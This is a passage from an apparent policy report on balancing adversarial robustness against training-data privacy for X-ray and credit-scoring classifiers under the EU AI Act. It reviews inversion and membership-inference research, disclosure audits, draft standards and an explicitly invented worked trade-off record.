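In a later study, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, the same three researchers reported that much of this privacy was only apparent (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026). They tested nine defences, an undefended model and three models trained in other common ways. They made two simple changes to the attack, using a different measure of progress and taking steps ten times as large. On the celebrity faces, leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 for every practical defence and training method. Only the deliberately fragile model from the earlier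 study still resisted the attack.

They also changed the judge. The usual judge is an ordinary network, which may itself rely on patterns that people can't see. Smith and colleagues trained a second judge adversarially and showed it the same reconstructions. Here are some of their results for the celebrity faces:

| Model | Standard attack | Adapted attack | Standard attack, adversarially trained judge |
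|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| Later layers retrained (TL-DMI) | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| Overconfident training (NegLS) | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Decoy patterns (Trap-MID) | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| Strong adversarial training | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |

The results in the last row conflict. Measured with the ordinary judge, adversarial training halved the leakage, so robustness and privacy improved together. Measured with the other judge, it almost doubled the leakage. Smith and colleagues don't treat either judge as definitive. The second may be biased towards reconstructions from robust models because it relies on the same sort of pattern. Since the harm is that somebody recognises a face, it would be sensible to have people judge the reconstructions.

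With the adapted attacks and the new judge, the link between robustness and leakage extends to defences that the first study excluded. Smith and colleagues fitted the formula only to undefended models and the original three defences, then predicted leakage for the rest. Replacing the standard attack and judge raised the fit from 0.60 to 0.74 and reduced the typical error from 28 percentage points to 16. These results support a general relationship, but the fit is well below the original 0.95, and an error of 16 points is far too large for an assessor to accept a robustness score in place of a privacy test.

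Both studies come from one group and use mostly faces, so an independent replication would be valuable. But weak attacks can understate leakage whether or not the formula holds. A developer who had bought the overconfident model and run the standard attack would have reported leakage of about 10%, although two small changes to the attack were enough to reach 69%.

### Inversion and membership are different leaks

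The face reconstructions probably don't apply to the X-ray classifier. Modern inversion attacks recover a likeness of a category, and in face recognition each category is a person. The X-ray classifier has two categories, pneumonia and no pneumonia, so a successful inversion would produce a typical chest X-ray with pneumonia, like those in any textbook. The risk for the HIV clinic's patients is membership inference.

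In the bank's case, someone who knows most of a former customer's record tries to guess one missing field, the income. People also call this model inversion, but it has little in common with generating faces, and the loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points can't be used to estimate the loss in the bank's case.

Another experiment by Torp and colleagues shows that the two leaks can differ greatly. They shuffled the names on the training images so that the model could only memorize them. The model matched 99.6% of the training images to their shuffled names but got only 0.1% of new images right. Inversion failed completely, because the model had learned nothing general about anybody's face. But membership inference would be trivial for an attacker who knew the shuffled names, because if the model gives an image its shuffled name, that image was almost certainly in the training data. So the claim in their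 title, that reducing stored information doesn't cause privacy, holds for inversion but shouldn't be extended to membership inference.

The European Data Protection Board is therefore right to list the two attacks separately. If one attack fails, a developer can't treat that as evidence about the other.

### How serious the attacks are in practice

Some researchers think the literature exaggerates the danger of privacy attacks. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), Domingo-Ferrer argues that EU rules wrongly treat releasing a model and releasing its training data as about equally risky. If he is right, providers may be sacrificing accuracy, and perhaps robustness, to prevent attacks that would rarely work.

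In a rough version of the argument about membership inference, Alice knows her neighbour Neil's age, job and postcode, and finds that a matching record was in the training data. Unless the data covered the whole population, Neil can plausibly deny that the record is his, because it might belong to someone else with the same details. If the data covered everyone, Alice learns nothing by finding Neil in it. She might still learn his income, but only if everyone who matches his details has a similar one.

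This argument works well for the bank, because its training data covers only some of the population, its customers' incomes vary, and the fact that someone once had a loan is seldom secret. It is much weaker for the clinic. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership reveals a diagnosis when everyone in the data has the same disease. The outsider in the earlier example also has the patient's actual scan, not a list of details that might fit several people, so it would be hard to claim that the match was somebody else.

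Domingo-Ferrer is also sceptical about reconstruction, because trying every possible image is computationally infeasible and an attacker who does produce a plausible record can't be sure it is real. This argument is persuasive for exact copies of training images, but the face attacks don't need exact copies, and a recognisable likeness may be harmful enough. Guessing a single income doesn't require searching every possible record either.

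Experiments by Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer give the sceptics their best evidence. They point out that earlier tests often attacked models that were highly overconfident on their training data. On CIFAR-10, they added standard measures against overfitting, such as training on rotated and recoloured copies of the images. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of training images that the LiRA attack identified fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. It fell to 0.5% when they also started from a model already trained on other images. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with the first change and to 97.0% with both.

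Here, protecting privacy involved no trade-off. Rotated and recoloured copies may well also help a classifier cope with a new scanner, although Jebreel and Sánchez didn't test that. If they do, privacy and what the AI Act calls robustness can improve together. Jebreel and Sánchez didn't include adversarially trained models, so their results don't show whether the same measures would cancel out the leak that Song and colleagues found.

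Jebreel and Sánchez also tested LiRA under more realistic conditions, in which the attacker can't tune the threshold on the target model's own training data and most of the people checked aren't in that data. With a very strict threshold and the measures against overfitting, LiRA's identifications of people as being in the data were correct 91% of the time on average if one in ten of those checked was in it, and 67% if one in a hundred was. They conclude that the attack becomes unreliable for identifying individuals.

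An employer who thought there was a 10% chance that an applicant had attended the HIV clinic would, after the attack, think it was 91%. The applicant could in theory still deny it, but that wouldn't help much. Jebreel and Sánchez say that a moderate success rate doesn't remove the risk, but they show that few people are exposed in this way. At such a strict threshold, LiRA found only about one member in 400, or 50 patients out of 20,000.

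When the researchers repeated the training with different random choices, LiRA identified largely different records as certain members. A ranking of records by vulnerability was more stable, though not for the few at the very top. A developer therefore can't run the attack once, remove the exposed patients' records and declare the model safe.

Domingo-Ferrer concludes that differential privacy may often be unnecessary, since it can reduce accuracy by more than ten percentage points. For a model like the bank's, it seems reasonable to try ordinary measures first and then test the resulting model with thorough attacks. The conclusion is harder to accept for the clinic's scans, because the European Data Protection Board's test covers every person in the data and is meant to rule out even a small number of confident identifications.

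### Medical images and credit data

The experiments described here used celebrity faces, dogs, clothing, handwritten digits, traffic signs and small everyday photographs, not medical images or credit records. Researchers like these collections because everyone can compare results on them, but none of the figures above is an estimate for a hospital or a bank.

The closest data to credit records is a set of 197,324 shopping records that Jebreel and Sánchez tested. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 4.5% of the records used in training, and 0.8% after measures against overfitting. Models trained on tables of personal records can therefore leak information about who was in the training data. But each record is a list of 600 purchase features, and LiRA's inventors thought the set too simple to represent realistic risks. The shopping data also doesn't show how well a credit model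 would resist manipulation. An applicant who borrows money for a month to look better off changes one or two figures substantially, while nearly all the robustness tests above change every pixel slightly.

The mechanism that Song and colleagues describe should also apply to X-rays, because adversarial training makes the model fit its training images more closely, whatever they show. The size of the effect is unknown. Hospitals often have few scans of rare conditions, which makes overfitting more likely. But developers of medical models often start from a model trained on other images, which reduced leakage in the CIFAR-10 tests.

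A provider who wants to know the trade-off in its own classifier will have to train versions with and without the defence on the same scans, then attack each one to test both robustness and privacy, using attackers that adapt to the defence. This takes a lot of computation, particularly to train the hundreds of imitation models that LiRA requires. An assessor shouldn't accept a cited experiment on celebrity faces as a substitute.

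## What providers disclose in practice

A provider that ran such tests would have figures for both robustness and leakage. Counting trade-off records can't yet show whether providers publish these figures, because the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet and no provider has had to write such a record. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who counted what manufacturers publish about medical AI already on sale, and from supervisors who asked financial firms how they manage their models. None of these researchers or supervisors reports a published trade-off between robustness and privacy, but none appears to have looked for one.

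### Medical AI on sale in Europe

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined what the public can learn about 14 radiology AI products with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product complies with EU law. These were all the class IIb products under the MDR that the researchers found on an independent register in January 2023, and four of them analyse chest X-rays. The researchers collected what they could from vendors' websites, open-access papers with a vendor author, and Eudamed. They then answered 55 questions about each product, giving one point for full information, half a point for partial information and zero if they found none.

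The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points, with a median of 29.1%. Of two chest X-ray products, Annalise Enterprise CXR scored 56.4% and SenseCare Chest DR Pro scored 8.2%. The same law applied to both, so it can hardly explain the difference. What the public knew about a product depended largely on whether its vendor had chosen to publish research. Every product with a scientific paper scored at least 22.7%, while the rest scored at most 11.8%.

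A few of the questions concerned robustness, security or data protection:

- For only one product, a breast-screening tool, could the researchers find results for scanners from different manufacturers.
- Two vendors' websites showed a cybersecurity certificate.
- Three vendors' websites showed a certificate of compliance with the GDPR.

A hospital could not learn from any of this whether a classifier resists altered pixels or whether membership inference works on it. The HIV clinic's patients would have trouble even finding out whether a product might have used their scans, because seven of the 14 vendors' products had no public information about training data.

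One researcher did all the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each website, so some information probably escaped notice. Fehr and colleagues reply that few members of the public would search for longer. That is a fair point about patients, but a hospital about to buy a classifier would ask the vendor, and the scores don't measure what vendors tell their customers or the authorities. The scores also don't distinguish secrecy from a lack of testing. Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried the method on three tools in *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, and gave no points to developers who answered that they were not able to disclose something.

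A larger review suggests that vendors are publishing more research. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of 173 CE-marked products in March 2023, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. They point out that the clinical evidence manufacturers must collect under the MDR isn't public, so these papers are often all that outsiders have. Only 142 of the 421 newer papers used images from more than one manufacturer's machines, so they often won't help a hospital judge how a classifier would perform on a new scanner.

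Eudamed doesn't yet provide the missing information. According to *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, published in May 2026, the database was still incomplete and lacked details of what products do and how manufacturers validated them. It should be more complete now that the November registration deadline has passed, though still without test results.

### Devices cleared in the United States

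The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence on devices it has cleared, so researchers have much more material to study. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for words such as "robustness", "bias" and "repeatability". Seven reviewers then judged whether each mention came with real evidence on any of the six principles in FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for medical AI: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

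Robustness had the best result, with evidence in 299 summaries. That is 57.6% of the 519 summaries left after the researchers excluded 586 that contained no evidence relevant to their criteria, but only 27% of all 1,105.

Manufacturers mainly reported repeatability and reproducibility, although stress tests and resistance to noise would also have counted as evidence. Repeatability reveals little about how well a classifier performs with a new scanner. Tests at several sites or on several devices, which fall under the principle of universality, are more relevant to that problem. Salih and colleagues found evidence of universality in 174 summaries, about 16% of the full set.

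Neither security nor privacy is among the six principles. A manufacturer could satisfy all of them with a model that reveals who attended an HIV clinic, although in practice no summary contained evidence for all six. Other audits have the same gap. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* recorded study design, efficacy, data availability, safety reporting and bias. Its main result is the headline of a Radiology Business article, *Fewer than 30% of FDA-cleared AI devices share key safety, adverse event*. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covers devices listed up to August 2024 and concentrates on clinical testing. It found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices, according to RAPS (2025).

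Two groups did look at security. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) read the public documents on all 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. They recorded only whether the manufacturer mentioned cybersecurity, not what it had tested, and found a mention for 91 devices (54.2%).

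Almarie and colleagues also found that manufacturers of only 49 devices (29.2%) reported both sensitivity, the share of ill patients a device detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Without these figures for ordinary images, nobody outside the company can work out how much a defence against attacks has reduced a device's accuracy.

Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, applied a stricter standard by looking for the method each manufacturer used to assess security risks. For over 65% of devices, they found either no method or one they considered inadequate. Because that figure includes disclosed methods they considered inadequate, it doesn't measure how often manufacturers disclose a method. No summary mentioned such an assessment until 2014, and mentions have become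 more common since.

Manufacturers seem to respond when regulators take an interest in a subject. In the sample that Salih and colleagues analysed, the share of summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% to 33.5% between 2021 and 2025. They suggest that growing regulatory attention to bias may be the reason. Overall reporting across the six principles didn't improve. Manufacturers would probably include a sentence on leakage if the FDA asked for one, but general appeals for transparency seem to achieve little.

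### What financial firms tell their supervisors

Banks publish nothing comparable about their credit-scoring models, so the best evidence comes from confidential surveys whose results supervisors publish in aggregate. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK firms treat their customers, have run four surveys on AI. The UK isn't bound by the AI Act, so these surveys show how firms manage models in general, not how well they comply with EU law.

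The third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 respondents, of which 50 were UK banks and 19 were insurers. Three quarters of the firms already used AI. Their answers included the following:

| Practice | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Monitor accuracy and similar measures | 88% of AI users |
| Use some method to explain a model's results | 81% of AI users |
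| Monitor robustness and stability | 72% of AI users |
| Have data privacy and security practices that are not specific to AI | 66% of respondents |
| Have data privacy and security practices specific to AI | 19% of respondents |

The 72% figure is an encouraging sign that banks check for accidental failures, but it is much weaker evidence that they check for manipulation, because it may include banks that only compare predicted with actual defaults. The explanation methods could also help banks test for manipulation. The most popular one ranks inputs by their influence on the result, so a bank that saw the account balance near the top could test what happens when applicants borrow money for a month to raise it.

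Ordinary data security doesn't prevent leaks through a model's answers. The 19% with AI-specific practices are the most likely to have tried membership inference on their own models, but the figure doesn't show that any did.

Firms named data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI, and the safety, security and robustness of models as the largest non-regulatory constraint. But the supervisors asked about the two in separate lists, so the answers don't show how a firm chooses when privacy and robustness conflict.

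Many firms may not be able to choose. In 2024, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because other companies had built it. The Bank of England published the fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that third parties supply 53% of the systems that matter most to firms. The 2024 figures imply a share of about a third, although the two surveys may have defined these systems differently.

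Only 24% of firms say they know these third-party systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's assurances about security, according to *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Financial Times report. If suppliers trained credit-scoring models adversarially and never checked them for privacy leaks, most banks would have no independent way of finding out.

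About 100 firms completed the 2026 survey, and nobody checked their answers. Even if the firms had been a random sample, the 24% could easily be off by eight percentage points, and firms that answer a supervisor's questionnaire may be better organised than those that don't. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) adds examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and from a scheme in which firms test AI under the regulator's oversight. These examples can help a bank improve, but they don't show how common a practice is.

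### How much silence proves

A manufacturer that publishes nothing about leaks may never have tested for them, or it may have tested and kept the results confidential. Salih and colleagues warn against treating missing evidence as proof that a manufacturer broke the rules. Almarie and colleagues also acknowledge they may have undercounted, because they had only the public summaries.

The confidential file that a manufacturer sends to the FDA may contain far more. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, manufacturers should send the FDA a threat model that considers attacks specific to AI, and the defences the FDA recommends include adversarial training and differential privacy. A manufacturer could have tried both, found that they conflicted and explained its choice to the FDA without any of this becoming public.

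Missing test results are more informative when a manufacturer with good results would have published them. Manufacturers often publish repeatability results, so their absence is mild evidence that a manufacturer had no good results to show. If hardly any manufacturers publish leakage tests, one with excellent results would probably leave them out too, so their absence provides almost no evidence about the model.

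The audits are much better evidence of what readers can learn about models than of how the models perform. Whatever manufacturers have tested, a patient or researcher who relies on public documents will usually learn something about accuracy, less about robustness and almost nothing about training-data privacy.

### The case for publishing trade-offs

The simplest argument for publication is that people need to know about a choice to judge it. In *Why FDA Must Increase Transparency of Medical Devices Powered by Artificial Intelligence*, the Pew Charitable Trusts describe a model that analysed X-rays partly by recognising the type of machine that took them. Developers may keep a model's logic confidential, and Pew argues that with more openness from the start, someone might have corrected this flaw earlier. Salih and colleagues add that hospitals need comparable information to choose between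 products.

Informing hospitals alone wouldn't protect everyone, though, which is a reason to inform people other than the buyer. Suppose one classifier catches 80 of every 100 pneumonia cases on altered images, and an attacker can tell with 65% accuracy whether a scan was in its training data. A rival catches 70 cases, and the attacker's accuracy is 55%. A hospital that knew all four figures might still buy the first, because its patients would benefit while the HIV clinic's patients bore the greater privacy risk.

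EU law already has a precedent for a duty to publish trade-offs between robustness and privacy. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, partly so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. The clinic's patients also have rights that disclosure could help them enforce. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) notes that researchers had produced no guidance on how to write or judge these summaries, and offers a framework for doing so. A duty to publish trade-offs would need a similar framework.

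Providers might publish a lot of information that nobody can use. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) hypothesize that the FDA's summaries can be full of technical detail and still give outsiders little to assess or challenge. A differential privacy epsilon published without explanation would be an obvious example.

### The case against, and graded disclosure

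Publication could help attackers. Smith and colleagues found that small changes to an attack can greatly weaken some defences, so an attacker who knows which defence a provider uses can save time by preparing for it. Cullen and colleagues gave a similar warning about certificates for individual images. But the risk depends heavily on what the provider publishes, and neither epsilon nor a classifier's overall accuracy on altered images would help an attacker much.

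The other common objection is trade secrecy. Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that it may lead vendors to refuse to share training data, or even to summarise it. They reply that openness is likely to speed up the adoption of medical AI by making it safer and more reliable. This is plausible for the industry but less persuasive for a single vendor, which would reveal its methods while its rivals kept theirs secret. A legal duty on all vendors would remove much of that disadvantage. Adversarial training is also a published technique, so a vendor can disclose that it uses it without giving away its data or settings.

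Publishing the records could also make them worse. An engineer who expects journalists and opposing lawyers to read the file may not write "we accepted more leakage because the alternative failed on altered images". The resulting record could be too vague to help an assessor as much as a frank, confidential one would.

Graded disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail, answers most of these objections. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* applies this approach to medical AI and notes that the MDR already requires manufacturers to provide information relevant to the user. *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices*, by Shick, Webber and colleagues at the FDA (2024), lists healthcare providers, patients, carers, regulators and those who pay for care among the people who make decisions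 with such devices. *FDA officials say different communication methods needed to ensure AI/ML transparency* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the agency's officials have called for new ways of communicating with these groups.

For a trade-off between robustness and privacy, the division might look like this:

| Reader | What the provider would share | What it would hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Authority or outside assessor | The full record, the attacks and their results, and training data where needed | Nothing relevant to the assessment |
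| Hospital or bank | Test results for both properties, the reasons for the choice, and the safeguards to keep switched on | Working attacks and results for individual patients or customers |
| Public | Which property the provider favoured, overall results, and who checked them | Settings, code and the details of weaknesses |

The last item for the public matters because most published figures come from the developer. *SMART*, a proposed documentation card for clinical AI, lists the developer's own figures separately from evaluated ones. In its example, four performance figures are labelled "claimed" and the evaluated figures are still pending. A reader of such a card could see whether anyone had confirmed a provider's figure for leakage.

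Graded disclosure works only if somebody reads the confidential part. A notified body will normally read it for the X-ray classifier, and *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias* explains that this body can also examine the training data when its task requires it. The credit-scoring model's record may have no outside reader. The argument for publishing at least a short account is therefore stronger for the bank than for the manufacturer, even though the bank's supervisors have so far asked for less of this information than the FDA has.

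## Standards, conformity assessment and a worked trade-off record

Readers of a trade-off record need a criterion to judge it against. Article 15 of the AI Act offers only the word "appropriate", and an assessor can hardly reject a classifier for leaking too much information if nobody has set a limit. EU law leaves most of the work of setting such limits to harmonised standards, which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, "translate legal requirements into technical specifications".

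### How a standard makes "appropriate" testable

The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together, to write a standard. A committee of experts drafts it, and the bodies' national members then comment on the draft in a public enquiry. If the Commission is satisfied with the published standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements that the standard covers. Providers don't have to follow the standard, but those that don't must show by other means that they comply.

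A standard could set a numerical limit. For example, it could require that an attacker who wrongly identifies 1% of outsiders as being in the training data must not be able to identify more than 3% of the patients who are in it. It could instead specify the test method and leave the limit open. The least demanding approach is to have the provider choose a limit in advance, justify it and then meet it. Under such a standard, an assessor mostly checks whether the provider met the limit it chose.

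The drafts lean towards this last approach, understandably, because the committee is writing for every sector and no single number would suit both an X-ray classifier and a credit-scoring model. Under this approach, the quality of the provider's reasons matters more than whether it passed.

### Where the standards stand

The Commission made its first request in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a new one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. Only one harmonised standard for the Act existed by then. These are the standards that matter most for the trade-off ("prEN" marks a draft):

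| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted on 12 July 2026, presumption of compliance since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft in public enquiry from May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, including attacks on privacy | prEN 18282 | Draft in public enquiry from 7 May 2026, publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | New project, begun on 4 August 2026 |
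| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | New project, begun on 4 August 2026 |

The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers how a provider sets up and maintains its quality management system. The standard is therefore about the company more than the product, and a provider that follows it fully could still have to prove separately that its classifier resists altered images and doesn't reveal who attended the HIV clinic.

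Standards work on robustness is furthest behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute, shows that the committee began a combined standard on accuracy and robustness in May 2025. By July 2026, that standard was no longer on the list of major drafts in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. In August, the committee started again with two separate projects. The split may produce clearer documents, but it puts robustness, accuracy and privacy attacks into three different standards, and it is not obvious which of them should address conflicts among the three.

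EN 18286 took about a year to get from its enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, the two drafts from May 2026 would be ready around May 2027, about half a year before the high-risk rules apply to credit scoring. If the robustness project needs a year to reach its enquiry and another year after that, it would finish in about August 2028, when the rules start to apply to medical devices and eight months after they start to apply to banks. This is a rough estimate from one completed standard, but the bank should probably plan to do without the robustness standard. In the meantime, it can use the existing ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, though following that series gives the bank no presumption of compliance.

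Speeding up the standards can also delay improvements to them. In October 2025 the two bodies decided to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the formal vote on a standard if its enquiry goes well, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains. Comments from the enquiry are then held over until the next edition. If a patients' group used the 2026 enquiry to ask for a clause on conflicts between robustness and privacy, the first edition could therefore appear without it, even if the suggestion was good. The results of the enquiries on risk management and cybersecurity had apparently not appeared by early December.

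People outside the committee also have trouble following its work. In 2025 a complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and the minutes of Working Group 2, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) lists the risk management draft under that working group. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more transparent about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request is reasonable because the people who write the standards help decide how much leakage a provider can defend.

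### What the cybersecurity draft requires

The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, settles one of the doubts about Article 15. It defines a confidentiality attack as one that extracts, infers or reconstructs sensitive information about the training data, among other things. It gives membership inference and model inversion as examples, and says such attacks exploit a system's observable outputs. An outsider who runs an old scan through the X-ray classifier would therefore be carrying out a confidentiality attack, even though the classifier works normally. A standard can't change the meaning of the Act, but a provider that wants the presumption of conformity would have to accept the definition.

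The draft has clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control confidentiality attacks, as it does for altered inputs. Separate clauses cover adversarial testing (including assumptions about what the attacker knows) and confidentiality testing, followed by acceptance criteria and documentation. The draft is much more specific than the single line on cybersecurity measures in Annex IV.

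None of the draft's headings mentions a conflict between defences. A provider could adopt adversarial training under one clause and test for membership inference under another without comparing the results. If it tests the finished classifier both times, it will see how much the classifier leaks. To see how much of the leak came from adversarial training, it would also have to test a version trained without it.

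One of the draft's guiding principles comes close to requiring a trade-off record. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation. Suppose differential privacy would make the X-ray classifier too inaccurate for some patients. The provider could restrict access to the classifier instead, and its justification would have to explain how differential privacy would have reduced accuracy. But the principle applies only when a provider leaves a technique out, so it does not require a provider that adopts adversarial training to justify that choice, even if privacy suffers.

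### What the risk management draft requires

The cybersecurity draft passes the risks it identifies to the provider's general risk management, so the provider would have to weigh them against each other there. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Separate clauses cover the criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk that remains. An annex gives guidance on interference with fundamental rights, though providers don't have to follow it.

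The draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. This supports the broader reading of the Act, under which a leak from the HIV clinic's scans belongs in the risk file whether or not it counts as a security problem. The draft also says it isn't meant for managing risks to the provider itself, so a provider can't rate a leak as minor on the grounds that it expects no lawsuits.

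A test plan is a written document that sets out the test objectives and schedule and belongs in the risk management file. If the plan has a date, an assessor can check whether the provider chose its thresholds before seeing the results. Annex IV alone doesn't guarantee that an assessor can check this.

The draft also defines "state of the art" as generally accepted good practice, which is not necessarily the latest research. This is fair to a provider that hasn't adopted a combined method like the one Wu and colleagues tested on small photographs. But a provider might also cite the definition to avoid testing with adapted attacks like those of Smith and colleagues. An assessor should be stricter about tests than about defences, because real attackers will use a method before it is generally accepted.

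### Who checks

The provider of a credit-scoring model checks its own quality system and technical documentation, then declares that the model complies. For the X-ray classifier, a notified body carries out these checks. The assessment company BSI (2026) divides this work into assessing and monitoring the quality management system, reviewing the technical documentation, and verifying the models and datasets.

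Verifying the model matters most for the trade-off. An assessor who reads only the documentation can notice a missing test but can't easily tell whether a reported test was a serious attempt. With access to the training data, the assessor can run membership inference independently or at least check which scans the provider used in its test. Another draft standard, prEN 18285 on conformity assessment, could specify how thorough these checks should be.

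A standard that lets providers set their own thresholds works best if an outsider questions those thresholds, and credit-scoring providers have no such outsider. A single department at a bank could set a 20% limit for leakage, measure 15% in its model and declare that the model passes. If the X-ray classifier had the same limit, the notified body would probably ask why the manufacturer chose 20%.

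### An illustrative X-ray classifier

All the figures in this example are invented. A provider has one X-ray from each of 20,000 patients of the HIV clinic. It trains three versions of the X-ray classifier on them and tests each version on 2,000 new X-rays. Half of the new X-rays show pneumonia, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right 50% of the time. In 200 of the 2,000, the patient's lungs have scars from tuberculosis.

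| Version | Right on ordinary images | Right on scarred lungs | Right on altered images | Members identified at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 84% | 20% | 6% |
| Adversarially trained | 88% | 81% | 61% | 11% |
| Differentially private, epsilon 8 | 86% | 70% | 15% | 1.6% |

An attacker who only guessed would identify 1% of the members, or 200 patients. The attack identifies 1,200 patients from the standard version, 2,200 from the adversarially trained one and 320 from the private one. If an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that an applicant attended the clinic, a positive result raises that chance to 40%, 55% or 15% respectively. The private version's rate of 1.6% (320 patients) is a test result and not a guarantee, because the proof for an epsilon of 8 rules out almost nothing.

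Before training, on 1 March 2027, the provider set these thresholds:

- at least 85% right on ordinary images, and at least 80% in every patient group
- wrong answers on no more than 45% of altered images
- no more than 3% of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate

The provider also decided that the thresholds would apply to the whole system, including safeguards outside the model, and that it would choose the most accurate version that passed. An assessor should question the 45%, which is lenient. The provider justifies it by saying that a radiologist also reads every image.

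None of the three versions passes on its own. The standard version fails on altered images and leakage, and the adversarially trained one fails on leakage. The private version fails on altered images and, because it learned less from unusual cases, on scarred lungs. Scars from tuberculosis are common among people with HIV, so the version that best protects the privacy of the clinic's patients would give many people like them the least accurate diagnoses.

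### How safeguards change the choice

The provider next considers who could attack the classifier. Hospitals will run it on their own servers, and only staff will have accounts. The provider identifies three realistic threats: an intruder who alters images between the scanner and the classifier, someone with a staff password who runs an old scan through the classifier, and a thief who copies the whole model.

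The provider addresses the second threat by limiting access. The software shows only "pneumonia likely" or "pneumonia unlikely", without a confidence score, and gives one answer per scan. When the provider repeats its membership test under these conditions, the attacker identifies 1.4% of members with the standard version and 2.3% with the adversarially trained one.

As an input check against the intruder, each scanner attaches a digital signature to its images, and the software rejects any image altered after signing. The intruder can't easily make the classifier give a wrong answer, but can still stop it from answering, which leaves the radiologist to read the image unaided.

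| Version | No safeguards | Limited access | Limited access and input check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fails on altered images and leakage | Fails on altered images | Passes |
| Adversarially trained | Fails on leakage | Passes | Passes |
| Differentially private | Fails on altered images and scarred lungs | Fails on altered images and scarred lungs | Fails on scarred lungs |

With both safeguards, the provider can choose the standard version, which is more accurate. It would have to choose adversarial training if limited access were the only safeguard.

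Compared with the standard version, adversarial training causes 4 more errors in every 100 ordinary images and prevents 41 in every 100 altered ones. Without an input check, it would reduce total errors only if intruders altered more than about 9% of all images, which is hard to imagine in a hospital. However, this calculation gives every error equal weight, and an intruder could pick the patients for whom an error would do most harm. This is a reason to want the input check rather than rely on attacks being rare.

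The third threat remains, because a thief with a copy of the model can avoid both safeguards and identify 6% of the patients. Adversarial training would raise that figure to 11%, which is another reason against it.

The choice also depends on whether the hospital's scanners can sign images. If they can't, the hospital would need the adversarially trained version, and the provider would have to keep a separate record for it.

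### The trade-off record

The provider could write up its decision like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Standard training, with limited access and signed images. The model itself resists altered images less well than an adversarially trained one (20% right instead of 61%), in return for better accuracy and less leakage. |
| Options | Three versions trained on the same scans, each tested with and without the safeguards. All results attached. |
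| Thresholds | Limits for accuracy, altered images and leakage, signed on 1 March 2027, with a reason for each. |
| Tests | September 2027. Altered images: AutoAttack, changing no pixel by more than 4 of 255 levels. Leakage: LiRA with 256 imitation models, repeated with altered copies of each scan. With both safeguards on, the software refused all 2,000 altered images, and the attack identified 1.4% of members. |
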